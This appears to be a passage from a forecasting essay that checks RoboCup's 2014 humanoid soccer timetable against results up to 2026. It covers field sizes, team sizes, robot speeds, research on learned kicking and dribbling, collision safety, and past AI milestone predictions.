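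These results are a poor measure of the committee's foresight, because it was mostly predicting its own actions a few months later. It set the 2015 targets in 2014, and RoboCup based the first draft of the 2015 rules partly on them.

News reports from 2015 can also make the robots seem further along than they were. CBS News' *RoboCup 2015* (2015) reports that a University of Pennsylvania team beat the Iranian team Baset 5–4. Both were AdultSize teams, and the only AdultSize tournament in the rule book was the one-against-one dribbling contest, so the score probably came from that contest rather than a soccer match.

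### 2020: missed before the pandemic

By 2020 the league had fallen well behind. It had missed all four numerical targets and had two size classes where the committee had planned one. The rules for that season, RoboCup (2019), kept KidSize at four players on a 9-metre field. AdultSize had a 14-metre field but only two players per team. Both classes still played ten-minute halves, and KidSize robots could be 40 centimetres tall.

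The league had already decided not to meet these targets before the pandemic stopped the 2020 tournament in Bordeaux, France, since the rule book is dated 23 December 2019. The pandemic matters only for the items that someone had to watch robots do, including running and handling throw-ins, penalties and substitutions without human help. Those items can't be judged because there was no tournament.

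The league was still making progress. *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050* (Paetzel and Hofer, 2019) reports that AdultSize teams had just played two a side in Sydney, on a field twice the previous size. Robots in the smaller classes had scored goals in natural light, which changes during a match and confuses cameras. Paetzel and Hofer also wrote that the league would take "major steps" in 2020, following its roadmap. These were a freestyle soccer competition open to any two-legged robot and a demonstration event for researchers. Neither is in the 2014 timetable, so by then the league was interpreting its plan rather loosely.

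The league moved to simulation for the next season. RoboCup (2021) is a rule book for a virtual humanoid tournament, dated April 2021. Simulated matches could test the teams' software, but they couldn't reproduce overheating motors or flat batteries, which were among the problems holding the real robots back.

### 2025: three a side, with fewer people on the field

RoboCup's 2025 tournament was in Brazil. In AIhub's interview, Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee and researcher at the University of Naples, picks out two improvements in AdultSize. Teams had gone from two robots to three, and they no longer needed a team member to walk behind each robot, ready to catch it.

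Dropping the individual handlers may be the more important change. A robot that needs a person behind it can't seriously compete against people, and a match with eleven robots a side would have needed 22 handlers. The change also partly meets the 2020 target of play without human intervention, about five years late.

The league had still not met its numerical targets for 2025. The evidence is clearest for field size. RoboCup's 2023/24 rules have the same 9-metre and 14-metre fields as in 2020, and *Newsletter #2*, which introduced the 2026 season, describes these as the existing KidSize and AdultSize sizes. The other 2025 verdicts rest partly on evidence from nearby years. KidSize teams had four players in the 2020 rules, two short of the 2025 target. Halves lasted ten minutes in 2020, and most 2026 matches still lasted 20 minutes in total. The 2026 rules also have a division for small robots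 with no minimum height.

The league is behind its timetable even after allowing for the pandemic. If it lost two full years, the fair comparison for 2025 is the target for 2023. A straight line between the 20 metres planned for 2020 and the 30 metres planned for 2025 gives a 26-metre field in 2023, but the actual field in 2025 was 14 metres.

A forecaster who treated all twelve numerical targets as certain would have been right three times and wrong nine, for a Brier score of 0.75. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair, because the committee was writing a plan and never claimed certainty. The misses also aren't independent, because a league that keeps its small robots will probably keep its small field. But the league met none of the eight targets that the committee set more than a year ahead, which is a good reason not to use the 2030 targets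 as forecasts without adjustment.

RoboCup lists a revised draft roadmap from 2022, but the 2014 version is still useful because its target dates have had time to pass.

### The 2026 merger and the robots people could buy

The Humanoid Soccer League's first competition was the RoboCup German Open in Cologne in March 2026, according to *RoboCup German Open 2026* (2026) by B-Human, the team that DFKI runs with the University of Bremen. The league's first world championship followed in Incheon in July.

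The new league sorts robots into three divisions. Teams can choose a smaller or larger line-up, but if either team in a match chooses the smaller one, both must use it. For the Middle Division, the organisers planned to require the larger line-up from the quarter-finals onwards. The figures below are the limits they announced before the season. The winners in Incheon are from Smith (2026), in *#RoboCup2026*.

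| Division | Maximum height | Maximum weight | Players per team | Field | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 110 cm | 15 kg | Up to 4 or 7 | 9 × 6 m | Invic, Wuhan University |
| Middle | 125 cm | 25 kg | Up to 3 or 5 | 9 × 6 m to 14 × 9 m | B-Human, University of Bremen and DFKI |
| Large | 190 cm | 80 kg | Up to 3 or 5 | 14 × 9 m to 22 × 14 m | Hephaestus, Tsinghua University |

The runners-up were the Hamburg Bit-Bots in the Small Division, HTWK Robots from Leipzig in the Middle, and CAU Mountain&Sea from China Agricultural University in the Large. Chinese universities took the top three places in the Large Division and five of the nine across the three divisions.

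On paper, seven players in the Small Division would exceed the six planned for 2025. The number comes from the old Standard Platform League, where B-Human's robots had played with up to six field players and a goalkeeper. So by 2025 small humanoids had already played with more than six a side at RoboCup, but not in the Humanoid League, which wrote the timetable. A forecaster who asked about "humanoid robots at RoboCup" would have got a different answer from one who asked only about that league.

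In practice, most matches in 2026 had fewer players. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) describes three a side as the usual format at that year's events, with some matches at five a side.

The biggest change was the use of commercial robots, for which a team had been penalised 20% in 2002. According to DFKI, every team in the Middle Division used the same commercial platform. B-Human used the K1, made by the Chinese company Booster Robotics. UT Austin (2026) reports that many teams used the T1, another Booster robot, and credits it for much of the growth in the University of Texas team's competition, from four entrants in 2025 to 22 in 2026. That competition was evidently the Large Division, because the Texas team knocked out HTWK Robots in the quarter-finals, while HTWK Robots reached the final of the Middle Division.

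Commercial robots had helped newcomers before. The South Korean company Robotis introduced a small humanoid, the DARwIn-OP, in 2011, and in 2014 half of the KidSize teams that applied to compete used it or a robot based on it. But the league then went eleven years without meeting another of the timetable's numerical targets, so an affordable robot doesn't guarantee that the league's rules will catch up with the timetable.

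According to *B-Human '26*, many teams had worked with their 2026 robots for less than six months. The Texan team finished fourth despite several problems. It brought two robots and had to borrow a third from a shared pool. The borrowed one had different cameras and firmware, and adapting to it and to the competition field took up much of the first two days. The field was bigger than the one the team had practised on, and the robots had trouble locating themselves and finding the ball. At free kicks, they repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when none was on the field.

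B-Human had an easier time because it already had software for team play from the Standard Platform League and had trained its own walking and kicking, while many opponents relied on the manufacturer's movements. It won all eight of its matches in Incheon, scoring about nine goals a game, and beat HTWK Robots 6–0 in the final. Such scores reflect the gap between teams rather than progress in robot soccer, because a team can win 10–0 either by playing well or because its opponent can't find the ball.

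A smaller rule change brought the robots closer to ordinary soccer. In 2015 Gerndt and colleagues listed the referee's whistle as an open problem, because a robot might react to a whistle from the next field. Under RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026), robots had to listen for the whistle at kick-offs and penalties. A robot that missed it could wait for the referee's computer to send a radio signal ten seconds later.

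### Eleven against eleven

The match that drew the most attention took place on 5 July, after the official competition. B-Human and HTWK Robots each fielded eleven Booster robots, and B-Human won 4–0. The timetable scheduled eleven-a-side matches for 2040, so on team size alone the league was 14 years early.

Adding players had created a software problem as well as a need for 22 working robots. During a match, each B-Human robot repeatedly works out which teammate should take which position. It tries to minimize the longest distance any robot has to cover, then the second longest, and so on. B-Human's old program tried every possible arrangement. Six field players have 6! = 720 arrangements, which a robot can check quickly, but ten have 10! = 3,628,800, which took a desktop computer about 150 milliseconds. The robots update their decisions 60 times a second, so they have less than 17 milliseconds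 for all the computation in each update.

B-Human replaced the old program with one about 7,000 times faster, using a version of the Hungarian method, a 1955 algorithm that finds the best arrangement without trying them all. The team also borrowed ideas from RoboCup's simulation and small-robot leagues, which had coordinated large teams for years. None of this required the robots to walk or kick better, which helps explain why team size could increase from five to eleven in one afternoon.

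RoboCup's announcement suggests more than the match showed. It describes "two full-sized humanoid robot teams" playing a "full 11 vs. 11 full-sized soccer game". The first phrase is correct if "full-sized" refers to the number of players, but a reader could easily take it to mean adult-sized robots, which would be wrong. Both clubs had just played in the Middle Division, where no robot may be taller than 125 centimetres. That is about the height of a seven-year-old, and 15 centimetres below the minimum height planned for 2040.

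The game was also scaled down. DFKI reports that it lasted one half. The largest field in the league's rules measures 22 by 14 metres (308 square metres). A typical professional pitch measures 105 by 68 metres (7,140 square metres), about 23 times the area. With 22 players, each robot had an average of 14 square metres, compared with about 325 for a professional.

A pitch scaled down for players 125 centimetres tall instead of 180 would still be about 73 metres long and 47 metres wide. The goal on the largest field is 3 metres wide and 2 metres high, about a third of the area of a real one.

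Whether the match was the first of its kind also depends on the wording. B-Human's paper calls it the first eleven-a-side humanoid match in the world, while DFKI calls it the first in RoboCup's history. DFKI's narrower claim is easier to check because RoboCup keeps records of its own events, but nobody keeps a complete list of robot soccer matches elsewhere.

The match was still important. In January the technical committee thought it unlikely that anyone would use the large field at RoboCup 2026. Five months later, 22 humanoid robots played on it with no one walking behind them.

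### The Beijing events

B-Human then won two more competitions, the RoboCup Asia-Pacific Beijing Masters and the World Humanoid Robot Games. Every match there was five a side on the 22-metre field. Matches at the World Humanoid Robot Games lasted 30 minutes, 50% longer than in Incheon. B-Human also played another eleven-a-side demonstration match, against a team called HTWhIRLK, apparently a combination of HTWK Robots and whIRLwind Amsterdam.

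These regular matches are better evidence about the timetable than the eleven-a-side demonstrations. A demonstration shows that two willing teams can do something once, with no title at stake. In Beijing all the entrants, including the weak ones, had to play every match on the large field. The results were lopsided, with B-Human winning one match 24–0, but the large field, which the committee had not expected to use in July, had become standard at two competitions that season.

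The 22-metre field also meets the timetable's target for 2020, six years late. It is still 8 metres short of the one for 2025.

### Playing against people

The timetable has robots playing an amateur human team from 2030, and the committee suggested its own members as opponents. The matches were to be "competitive games", but the committee didn't define the phrase. A forecaster would have to replace it with a measurable criterion, such as the robots losing by no more than three goals.

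In RoboCup's Middle Size League, which uses wheeled robots, the winning team traditionally plays a short match against RoboCup trustees. These matches test whether robots can follow human opponents and avoid running into them, which a humanoid team will also have to do. Otherwise, they are poor evidence about the 2050 goal, because wheeled robots don't have to balance on two legs.

In 2025, the winning humanoid team in Brazil played a team of people that included Rossi. "Naturally, the human team won," she told AIhub, but she found the robots "surprisingly fast". The interview doesn't include the score, the length of the match or the number of players. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the match was competitive, and it would make a poor baseline for measuring progress. Future organisers could easily fix this by publishing a match report.

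The 2025 match came five years before the timetable's date for playing against people, but it didn't meet the full 2030 target, which also includes teams of up to eight robots at least a metre tall, a 50-metre field and 30-minute halves.

The accounts of RoboCup 2026 by RoboCup, DFKI, UT Austin and AIhub don't mention a humanoid match against people. But the league seems to be preparing for more such matches. It says in its newsletter that it plans to merge the three divisions into two, one for robots that could play against children up to age ten and one for robots that could play against teenagers and adults.

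### Ahead on one row and behind on another

One way to compare the different targets is to convert each result into the year when the timetable would have expected it. If a result x lies between a target a for year Y and the next target b, five years later, then

timetable year = Y + 5 × (x − a) / (b − a)

A 14-metre field, for example, lies between the 10 metres planned for 2015 and the 20 planned for 2020, so linear interpolation gives 2015 + 5 × 4/10 = 2017. The table uses the same method for three kinds of match from 2026, assuming that the 30-minute matches in Beijing had two equal halves.

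| Match in 2026 | Field length | Players per team | Minutes per half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Division, five a side | 14 m: 2017 | 5: 2017–18 | 10: 2015 |
| World Humanoid Robot Games | 22 m: 2021 | 5: 2017–18 | 15: 2017–18 |
| Eleven-a-side demonstration | 22 m: 2021 | 11: 2040 | Only one half played |

A journalist could truthfully report that the league is 14 years ahead of its timetable or 11 years behind it, depending on which column they used.

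The columns differ because they have different constraints. Fielding more players requires more robots and software that can coordinate them. Commercial models have made robots much easier to obtain, and two clubs can pool theirs for an afternoon. A longer field requires a large enough hall and robots that can see the ball from further away, keep track of their own position and move fast enough to cover the distance.

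Match length depends on batteries and on the tournament schedule. Gerndt and colleagues blamed limited battery capacity and heavy, inefficient motors for the ten-minute halves of 2015. Batteries are no longer the whole problem, since matches in Beijing lasted 30 minutes. But in 2026 so many teams had signed up that the committee doubted it could fit in a full round robin. Doubling the length of each game would have made scheduling even harder, so a league can fall behind on match length because it has become popular.

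The choice of a minimum robot height affects which teams can compete. Larger robots cost more and do more damage when they fall, and a high minimum would shut out teams that own small ones. The organisers of the new league deliberately kept a place for these teams in the Small Division, even though this meant ignoring the timetable's minimum. They expect to raise that division's upper limits in the next few years.

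The final match against the World Cup champions will need every column at once. If a forecaster estimates separately that robots will manage a full-sized field, a full team and two 45-minute halves by some date, then

P(all three) ≤ the smallest of the three probabilities

The eleven-a-side match is a good reason to raise the probability for the full team, but it should raise the probability for all three much less, because team size is no longer the part most likely to fail.

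## Measuring the gap to professional players

B-Human's robots, which won all their regular matches in 2026, walk at up to 2 metres per second. The fastest professional soccer players sprint at about 10. A player can reach a loose ball 20 metres away in about three seconds, while one of B-Human's robots needs at least ten.

Other humanoid robots are much faster. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). It averaged 11.6 m/s, compared with 10.4 m/s for Usain Bolt's world record. But the robot ran in a straight line without a ball, so its time is weak evidence about soccer.

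The table below therefore separates soccer robots from other humanoids. A dash means the sources discussed in this section don't report a figure, though one may exist elsewhere. The human figures are round numbers for elite men, so anyone resolving a forecast should use measurements from a named player-tracking dataset instead.

| | Robots in soccer matches | Humanoids in other tests | Elite male players |
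|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 2 m/s | 11.6 m/s, average over 100 m | About 10 m/s in a sprint |
| Turning speed | 120° per second | 170–230° per second | — |
| Distance covered | — | 21.1 km in a half-marathon | 10–13 km per match |
| Ball speed after a kick | — | Set to 8 m/s in tests | Over 30 m/s for a hard shot |
| Time to get up after a fall | — | — | — |
| Playing time per battery charge | — | — | No battery; 90 minutes plus stoppages |
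| Falls per match | — | None in one set of kicking trials | — |
| Removals per team per match | 0.4 penalties, mostly in 20-minute games | Not applicable | Well under one red card |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. B-Human's robots can stand up after a fall, and a volunteer with a match video and a stopwatch could count the falls and time how long the robots take to get up. Each robot also tracks its own position, so someone could use its log to work out how far it moved.

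Battery life is harder for outsiders to determine. Soccer matches at the World Humanoid Robot Games lasted 30 minutes, but a team that changes batteries at half-time needs only 15 minutes per charge. The half-marathon robot ran for 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), which doesn't mention whether the robot changed batteries.

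B-Human averaged 0.4 penalties per game, the lowest of any team at RoboCup 2026, but its games typically lasted 20 minutes, with three or five robots a side. A five-a-side game of that length gives each team 100 robot-minutes, compared with 990 in a 90-minute match with eleven a side. At the same rate per robot-minute, B-Human would collect about four penalties in a full match if all its games had been five a side, or nearly seven if they had all been three a side. Some RoboCup penalties remove a robot only temporarily, so they are less serious than red cards.

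Turning speed means little without the running speed that goes with it. A runner moving at speed v and turning at ω radians per second needs a sideways acceleration of

a = vω

At 2 m/s and 120° (2.1 radians) per second, the sideways acceleration is 4.2 m/s². Turning at the same rate at 10 m/s would require 21 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, and the runner's feet would slip. Robots and people both have to slow down to turn sharply, so a higher top speed doesn't necessarily make a robot more agile.

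### Faster on a track than on a field

Robots move fastest when they have the fewest other tasks. *Push the Limit* (2026) reports that a humanoid 1.8 metres tall ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.1 m/s. The researchers measured the distance with a tape and took the time from video. The robot weighed 60 kilograms, 10 less than the version in their other experiments. A second robot, 1.36 metres tall and trained with the same method, took 22 seconds.

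Two experiments with the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, allow a closer comparison. In *SPRINT*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a peak speed of 6 m/s. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) had the robot run for hundreds of metres at up to 3.3 m/s, and also combined their controller with cameras and planning software so that it could avoid obstacles outdoors. The two groups had different aims, so the whole difference in speed can't be attributed to the harder task. But a soccer player has to do what Olkin and colleagues' robot did while also controlling a ball, as B-Human's robots do at 2 m/s.

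### From camera image to kick

*B-Human '26* describes a program with well over 100 components, each handling one part of playing soccer. The robot starts by searching its camera image for balls and other robots, using a neural network that runs 60 times a second. The wide-angle lens stretches a ball near the edge of the image and makes robots there seem to lean, so the program then corrects the ball's position and estimates where each robot is standing. Separate code finds the field lines, their intersections and the penalty spots.

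Next, the robot estimates its position by comparing these lines with a map of the field. It uses a particle filter, which keeps several guesses about the robot's position and favours those that best match what the camera shows. B-Human thinks the typical error is below about 10 centimetres, based on comparing recorded data with match videos, but it hasn't yet checked this systematically with an external tracking system.

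The robot must also locate the ball, its teammates and its opponents. It keeps several hypotheses about the ball, some for a rolling ball and some for one at rest, and uses a model of friction to predict where a rolling ball will stop. It locates teammates by combining the positions they send over wireless with its own camera images, because wireless often fails at competitions. B-Human's robots don't share information about opponents, so each one tracks only the opponents it has seen recently.

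To divide up the work, the robots then vote on a formation, such as one defender, one midfielder and two forwards, and each calculates which teammate should take which position. Normally one robot goes for the ball, the one with the shortest estimated time to get behind it, facing the opponents' goal. A robot lying on the ground adds time to its estimate, and the one already playing the ball gets a bonus so that two robots don't keep swapping jobs. When robots have different estimates of where the ball is, B-Human prefers two to chase it rather than none.

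A robot with the ball decides whether to pass or shoot by comparing its estimated chance of scoring with the estimated chance that a pass leads to a goal, which is the chance that the pass arrives multiplied by the chance that the receiver then scores. If these are 70% and 30%, the pass has a 21% chance of leading to a goal, so the robot should pass if its own shot has a 15% chance.

Finally, the robot has to walk to the ball and kick it. B-Human uses separate learned skills for walking, for kicking at different strengths and for standing up.

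This system depends on wireless messages, which are the only way B-Human's robots communicate. The league allows each team 12,000 per match, or ten a second in a 20-minute game. The model question for the 2050 goal bans radio, so the robots would have to rely on sounds, gestures and what they can see. That gap comes from the rules, and engineers could work on it now by playing practice matches with the wireless off.

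### Learning to move in simulation

The walking and kicking skills come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called a policy, takes in sensor readings and sends a target angle to each joint, usually 50 times a second. In a simulator, it earns rewards for results such as moving the ball towards the goal and loses points for jerky or wasteful movements. The training algorithm then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and falls do no damage.

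Getting the policy to work on a real robot is difficult because the simulator never reproduces friction, motor delays or camera errors exactly. Researchers usually vary these properties at random during training so that the policy works across a range of them.

*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, a thesis submitted in April 2023, reports policies that could kick, walk and jump in simulation but didn't transfer to the real robot. According to the thesis, no team in RoboCup's Humanoid League had yet made reinforcement learning work for such skills on a physical robot. Two years later, the league's AdultSize champions were using a learned controller, so a forecaster who had treated the 2023 failure as a lasting limit would have been wrong by then.

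Those champions were Tsinghua University's Hephaestus team. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes their controller, which runs on the Booster T1, a robot 1.2 metres tall that weighs 30 kilograms. The researchers trained the controller with simulated camera data that included errors and missed detections. It also uses the past second of observations to help estimate the ball's position. In the last second before a kick, this cut the typical position error from 34 to 19 centimetres. The robot's foot is about 23 centimetres long, so an error of 34 centimetres could easily make it miss the ball.

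Wang and colleagues compared their controller with the rule-based strategy of a RoboCup runner-up. Each robot started 1.5 metres from the ball. The rule-based robot took about two seconds to kick when it was facing the goal and about five when the goal was behind it. The learned controller took about 1.5 seconds in every direction, with turning speeds reaching 3 to 4 radians (170° to 230°) per second. In ten real attempts from each position, the robot never fell, and it scored 80% to 90% of the time from the front of the field and 60% to 70% from the back.

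Hephaestus scored 76 goals and conceded 11 in winning RoboCup 2025 and that year's World Humanoid Robot Games. Yet its learned controller doesn't account for teammates or opponents, and it can't dribble or deliberately pass. RoboCup titles are therefore a poor measure of the remaining gap, because a team can dominate robot soccer with skills that would be hopeless against professionals.

### How good are the kicks?

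*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) splits the training into four stages. A "teacher" policy with perfect information about the ball learned first to chase it and then to kick it towards a goal. A "student" policy learned to copy the teacher using imperfect information, and then trained further by itself. The last stage raised its success rate in simulation from 52% to 80%.

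On a real T1, the student scored on 10 of 15 attempts (67%), with three attempts from each of five ball positions. With so few attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true scoring rate runs from about 42% to 85%, so a forecaster shouldn't read much into the difference between this result and a rival's 80%.

The choice of unit can also make kicks seem more accurate than they are. Xu and colleagues report an average kick accuracy of 0.956 in simulation, measured as the cosine of the angle between the ball's path and the direction of the goal. That corresponds to an angle of 17°, which would make the ball miss by about 6 metres over 20 metres. The paper's figures for kicking power are even harder to use, since the text gives a maximum ball speed of 4.13 m/s and a table gives 1.05 m/s for what seems to be the same policy.

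Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results with the Unitree G1 in *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*. Their policy first learned to imitate 13 human kicks and then to adapt them to different ball positions. Standing 5 metres from an empty goal 2 metres wide, the robot scored on 39 of 45 attempts on hard ground and 36 of 45 on grass.

Much of this success came from modelling the ball carefully. The researchers dropped and rolled a real ball on both surfaces and adjusted the simulator until its ball behaved the same way. A policy trained without this step scored only 18 times in 45 attempts on grass. The robot also used lidar, which RoboCup wouldn't allow, to keep track of its position when the ball was out of view.

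Kong and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to rate how human the simulated kicks looked. The highest rating, 8.5 out of 10, went to a version trained without the rewards for approaching and striking the ball. That version scored a goal in 4% of its attempts. The full system was rated 8.0 and scored in nearly all of its attempts. A video of a robot moving gracefully is therefore weak evidence that it can play soccer well.

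Trapping and dribbling are harder to transfer to real robots than shooting. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, trained a single policy to move, dribble, trap and kick, starting from about 2.5 hours of recorded human soccer movements. They then tested each skill 20 times on a real G1:

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ball direction, kicking | 4.1° | 10.4° |
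| Error in ball speed, kicking | 8% | 47% |
| Error in ball direction, dribbling | 3.8° | 16.5° |
| Error in ball speed, dribbling | 9% | 30% |
| Distance the ball moves after a trap | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |

The real kicks were too hard, perhaps because the simulated ball was rigid and a real one deforms. In separate kicking tests, Shao and colleagues set the target speed to 8 m/s, the figure in the first table. Even if the real ball left the foot 47% faster than that, it would travel at less than 12 m/s, well short of a hard professional shot.

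Joining skills adds chances to fail. In simulation, the policy switched successfully from running to dribbling 78.5% of the time and from dribbling to kicking 87.5% of the time. If these chances are independent, the robot would complete the whole sequence about 69% of the time (0.785 × 0.875), with no defender in the way. On the real robot, the policy also needed motion-capture cameras to locate the ball, so it couldn't yet play on an ordinary field.

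### What is missing from the robots' game

Robots can now do most of what a player does with a ball on the ground, at least at a basic level, but they are less capable with a ball in the air. B-Human lists tracking and playing flying balls as its top priority for future work. The software described in *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* assumes that the ball is on the floor and uses a height limit of 0.3 metres to reject false detections. That was sensible for winning RoboCup 2024, but it means the robot would ignore a high cross. The problem is mainly one of control, including the software that interprets camera images. *Humanoid Goalkeeper* (2025) describes a humanoid that learned to intercept fast flying balls by choosing its movements according to where the ball would arrive, so existing hardware can already handle some flying balls.

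Heading the ball requires better hardware as well as better control. The robot has to time a jump, and its head, which usually holds its cameras, has to withstand the impact. If a full-sized ball weighing about 0.43 kilograms arrives at 15 m/s and stops in a hundredth of a second, the average force is 0.43 × 15 / 0.01, or about 650 newtons, and a rebound would increase it. Engineers would have to protect the cameras without blocking their view.

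Tackles are first of all a control problem. Wang et al. and Xu et al. both pushed their simulated robots at random during training. This teaches balance, but a robot must also respond to opponents to shield the ball or time a challenge. Robots also break when they fall. Rossi et al. warn that even robots smaller than people risk permanent damage, for example broken fingers, short circuits and torn cables. The 2024 champions expected breakages and designed a foot attachment that they could replace in about ten seconds.

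Kong and colleagues' results suggest that grass is becoming less of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues' robot also played on soil, asphalt, stone and rubber without training on data from those places. Rain is mostly a hardware problem. Covering the electronics keeps water out, but Rossi and colleagues note that shielding a robot's inner parts makes them harder to repair on the spot, and it can also trap heat.

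Playing for 90 minutes is a hardware problem too, since it depends on batteries, motor temperatures and wear. The model question makes this easier by letting staff change batteries at half-time, so each charge has to last only about 50 minutes, including stoppages. A half-marathon robot has already run for that long, but steady running strains motors less than repeated sprints, turns and kicks.

### When a robot runs into a person

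A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 25-kilogram robot walking at 2 m/s has 50 joules. The 60-kilogram sprinter in *Push the Limit* had about 1,500 joules at its average speed of 7.1 m/s, or 30 times as much. Robots fast enough to compete with professionals will therefore be far more dangerous than the ones people play against at RoboCup today.

Collision energy alone doesn't rule out a match. An 80-kilogram player running at 7.1 m/s has about 2,000 joules of kinetic energy, and professionals collide with each other every week. But people have soft tissue and usually try to protect themselves and each other. A robot has rigid parts, gaps between its joints that can trap a finger, and motors that may keep pushing after contact.

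Industrial robots detect collisions and stop within milliseconds. Rossi and colleagues think this works well in a confined space, but a robot on two legs can fall on somebody. If a 70-kilogram robot 1.8 metres tall switches off while standing, its centre of mass drops by almost 0.9 metres, releasing about 600 joules. An emergency stop could therefore cause the injury it was meant to prevent. A safer robot would keep its balance after a collision or, if it had to fall, would fall away from people.

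Stronger outer shells could make the problem worse, because they protect the robot but may hurt the person. Hardware changes such as padding and lighter limbs would help, but falling safely depends on control. The rules also have to specify how much contact is acceptable and what tests a robot must pass before it plays against people. Wang and colleagues' robot has taken shots against a human goalkeeper, but none of the kicking experiments described above tested what happens when a robot runs into someone.

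### Where the speed trend leads

The 100-metre results show how badly a trend line can mislead. The best time at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in 2025, was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). That is 4.7 m/s. By the end of the 2026 games, the record was 11.6 m/s, a rise of 6.9 m/s in one year. If speed kept rising by the same amount each year, robots would run at

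11.6 + 24 × 6.9 ≈ 177 m/s

in 2050, or about 640 km/h. If it kept rising by the same percentage instead, they would pass the speed of light in 2045.

Even the starting point is uncertain, because the newspaper later reported the best 2025 time as "over 12 seconds". Using 12 seconds would roughly halve the yearly increase, but the line would still reach about 320 km/h by 2050.

Forecasts based on older figures would instead have underestimated progress. In 2024, Rossi and colleagues gave the top speed of the fastest known motor-driven humanoid, Honda's ASIMO, as 9 km/h (2.5 m/s). A forecaster who started from that figure would hardly have expected a robot to beat Bolt's time two years later.

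The speed of robots in matches is the more relevant trend, and the best figure for it is B-Human's 2 m/s. If that speed grows by 10% a year, soccer robots will reach 10 m/s in 2043, but at 5% a year they won't reach it until 2059. A single measurement can't show which growth rate is right, so the league should publish the figure every year.

Soccer also requires much more of a runner than speed. In *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026), robot builders describe sprinting as the easy part. *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that three days after that first record, another robot ran 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. Dennis Hong, whose UCLA laboratory built the 2024 RoboCup champion, called the run "a significant milestone" but said the fall raised harder questions, such as whether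 robots can stop safely and recover from mistakes.

Suppose that by 2050 robots can sprint, stop and turn as well as professionals. They would still need to keep the ball, and passing accuracy could decide the match. Shao and colleagues' real robot had an average direction error of 10.4° when kicking. Over a distance d, an error of θ puts the ball off target by

d × tan θ

which comes to 3.7 metres for a 20-metre pass. Suppose the receiver can reach a ball up to 1.5 metres to either side. The pass then has to be within 4.3° of the right direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the target, about 26% of passes will be good enough. The chance of completing three in a row is 0.26³, or less than 2%. A top professional team completes around 85% of its passes, which gives it a 61% chance of completing three.

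Faster robots would help, because the receiver could reach more of the bad passes. If it could cover 3 metres to either side, 49% of passes would arrive, and the chance of completing three in a row would rise to 12%. But to complete 85% of passes, the robots would also have to cut their average error from 10.4° to about 4.7°.

This calculation favours the robots because it ignores opponents. A ball rolling at 8 m/s takes at least 2.5 seconds to travel 20 metres, and in that time a professional can run about 15 metres to intercept it. Robots could pass harder, but the receiver would then have to control a faster ball. Wang and colleagues' robot coped well with balls rolling at up to 0.5 m/s but succeeded less often at higher speeds. A firm professional pass travels at 15 m/s or more, at least 30 times as fast. A robot that could control such a pass using only its own cameras would matter more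 to a forecaster than another sprint record.

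## Learning from earlier milestones that were met or missed

Forecasters can also estimate how often people who set a date for a hard technical achievement reach it on time, which measuring the gap between robots and professionals doesn't show. They do this with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. If engineers reached three of ten comparable milestones by the deadline, the base rate for success is 30%, and a forecaster can start there and adjust for whatever is unusual about RoboCup.

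The table lists six well-known dated milestones in AI and robotics. The last column shows when somebody first achieved the milestone or something very close to it.

| Milestone | Set by | Year set | Deadline | On time? | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957–58 | 1967–68 | No | 1997, 29 years late |
| Program beats David Levy in a chess match | John McCarthy, in a bet with Levy | 1968 | 1978 | No | 1989, 11 years late |
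| Program beats a professional at Go | Ing Chang-ki, as a prize | About 1985 | 2000 | No | 2015, 15 years late |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles are unmanned | US Congress | 2000 | 2015 | No | Not yet, over 10 years late |
| Driverless vehicle finishes a 142-mile desert course | DARPA | 2003 | March 2004 | No | 2005, 19 months late, on a similar course |
| Driverless vehicle finishes a 132-mile desert course | DARPA | 2004 | October 2005 | Yes | On the day |

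### Chess and Go

Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, announced the chess forecast in a talk in late 1957 and published it with Newell the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the forecast, which was that a computer would be champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". At the time, one program played checkers fairly well, and several others played rudimentary chess.

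*ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov's defeat, attributes Simon and Newell's missed prediction to researchers grossly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it would be to model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions rather than by modeling human thought. Simon and Newell also underestimated how much computing power would be needed. In 1984, 13 years before Deep Blue's win, a panel of experts still couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

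Levy's bet began with a casual chess game at a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet that none would. Other researchers joined the bet, and the stakes reached £1,250.

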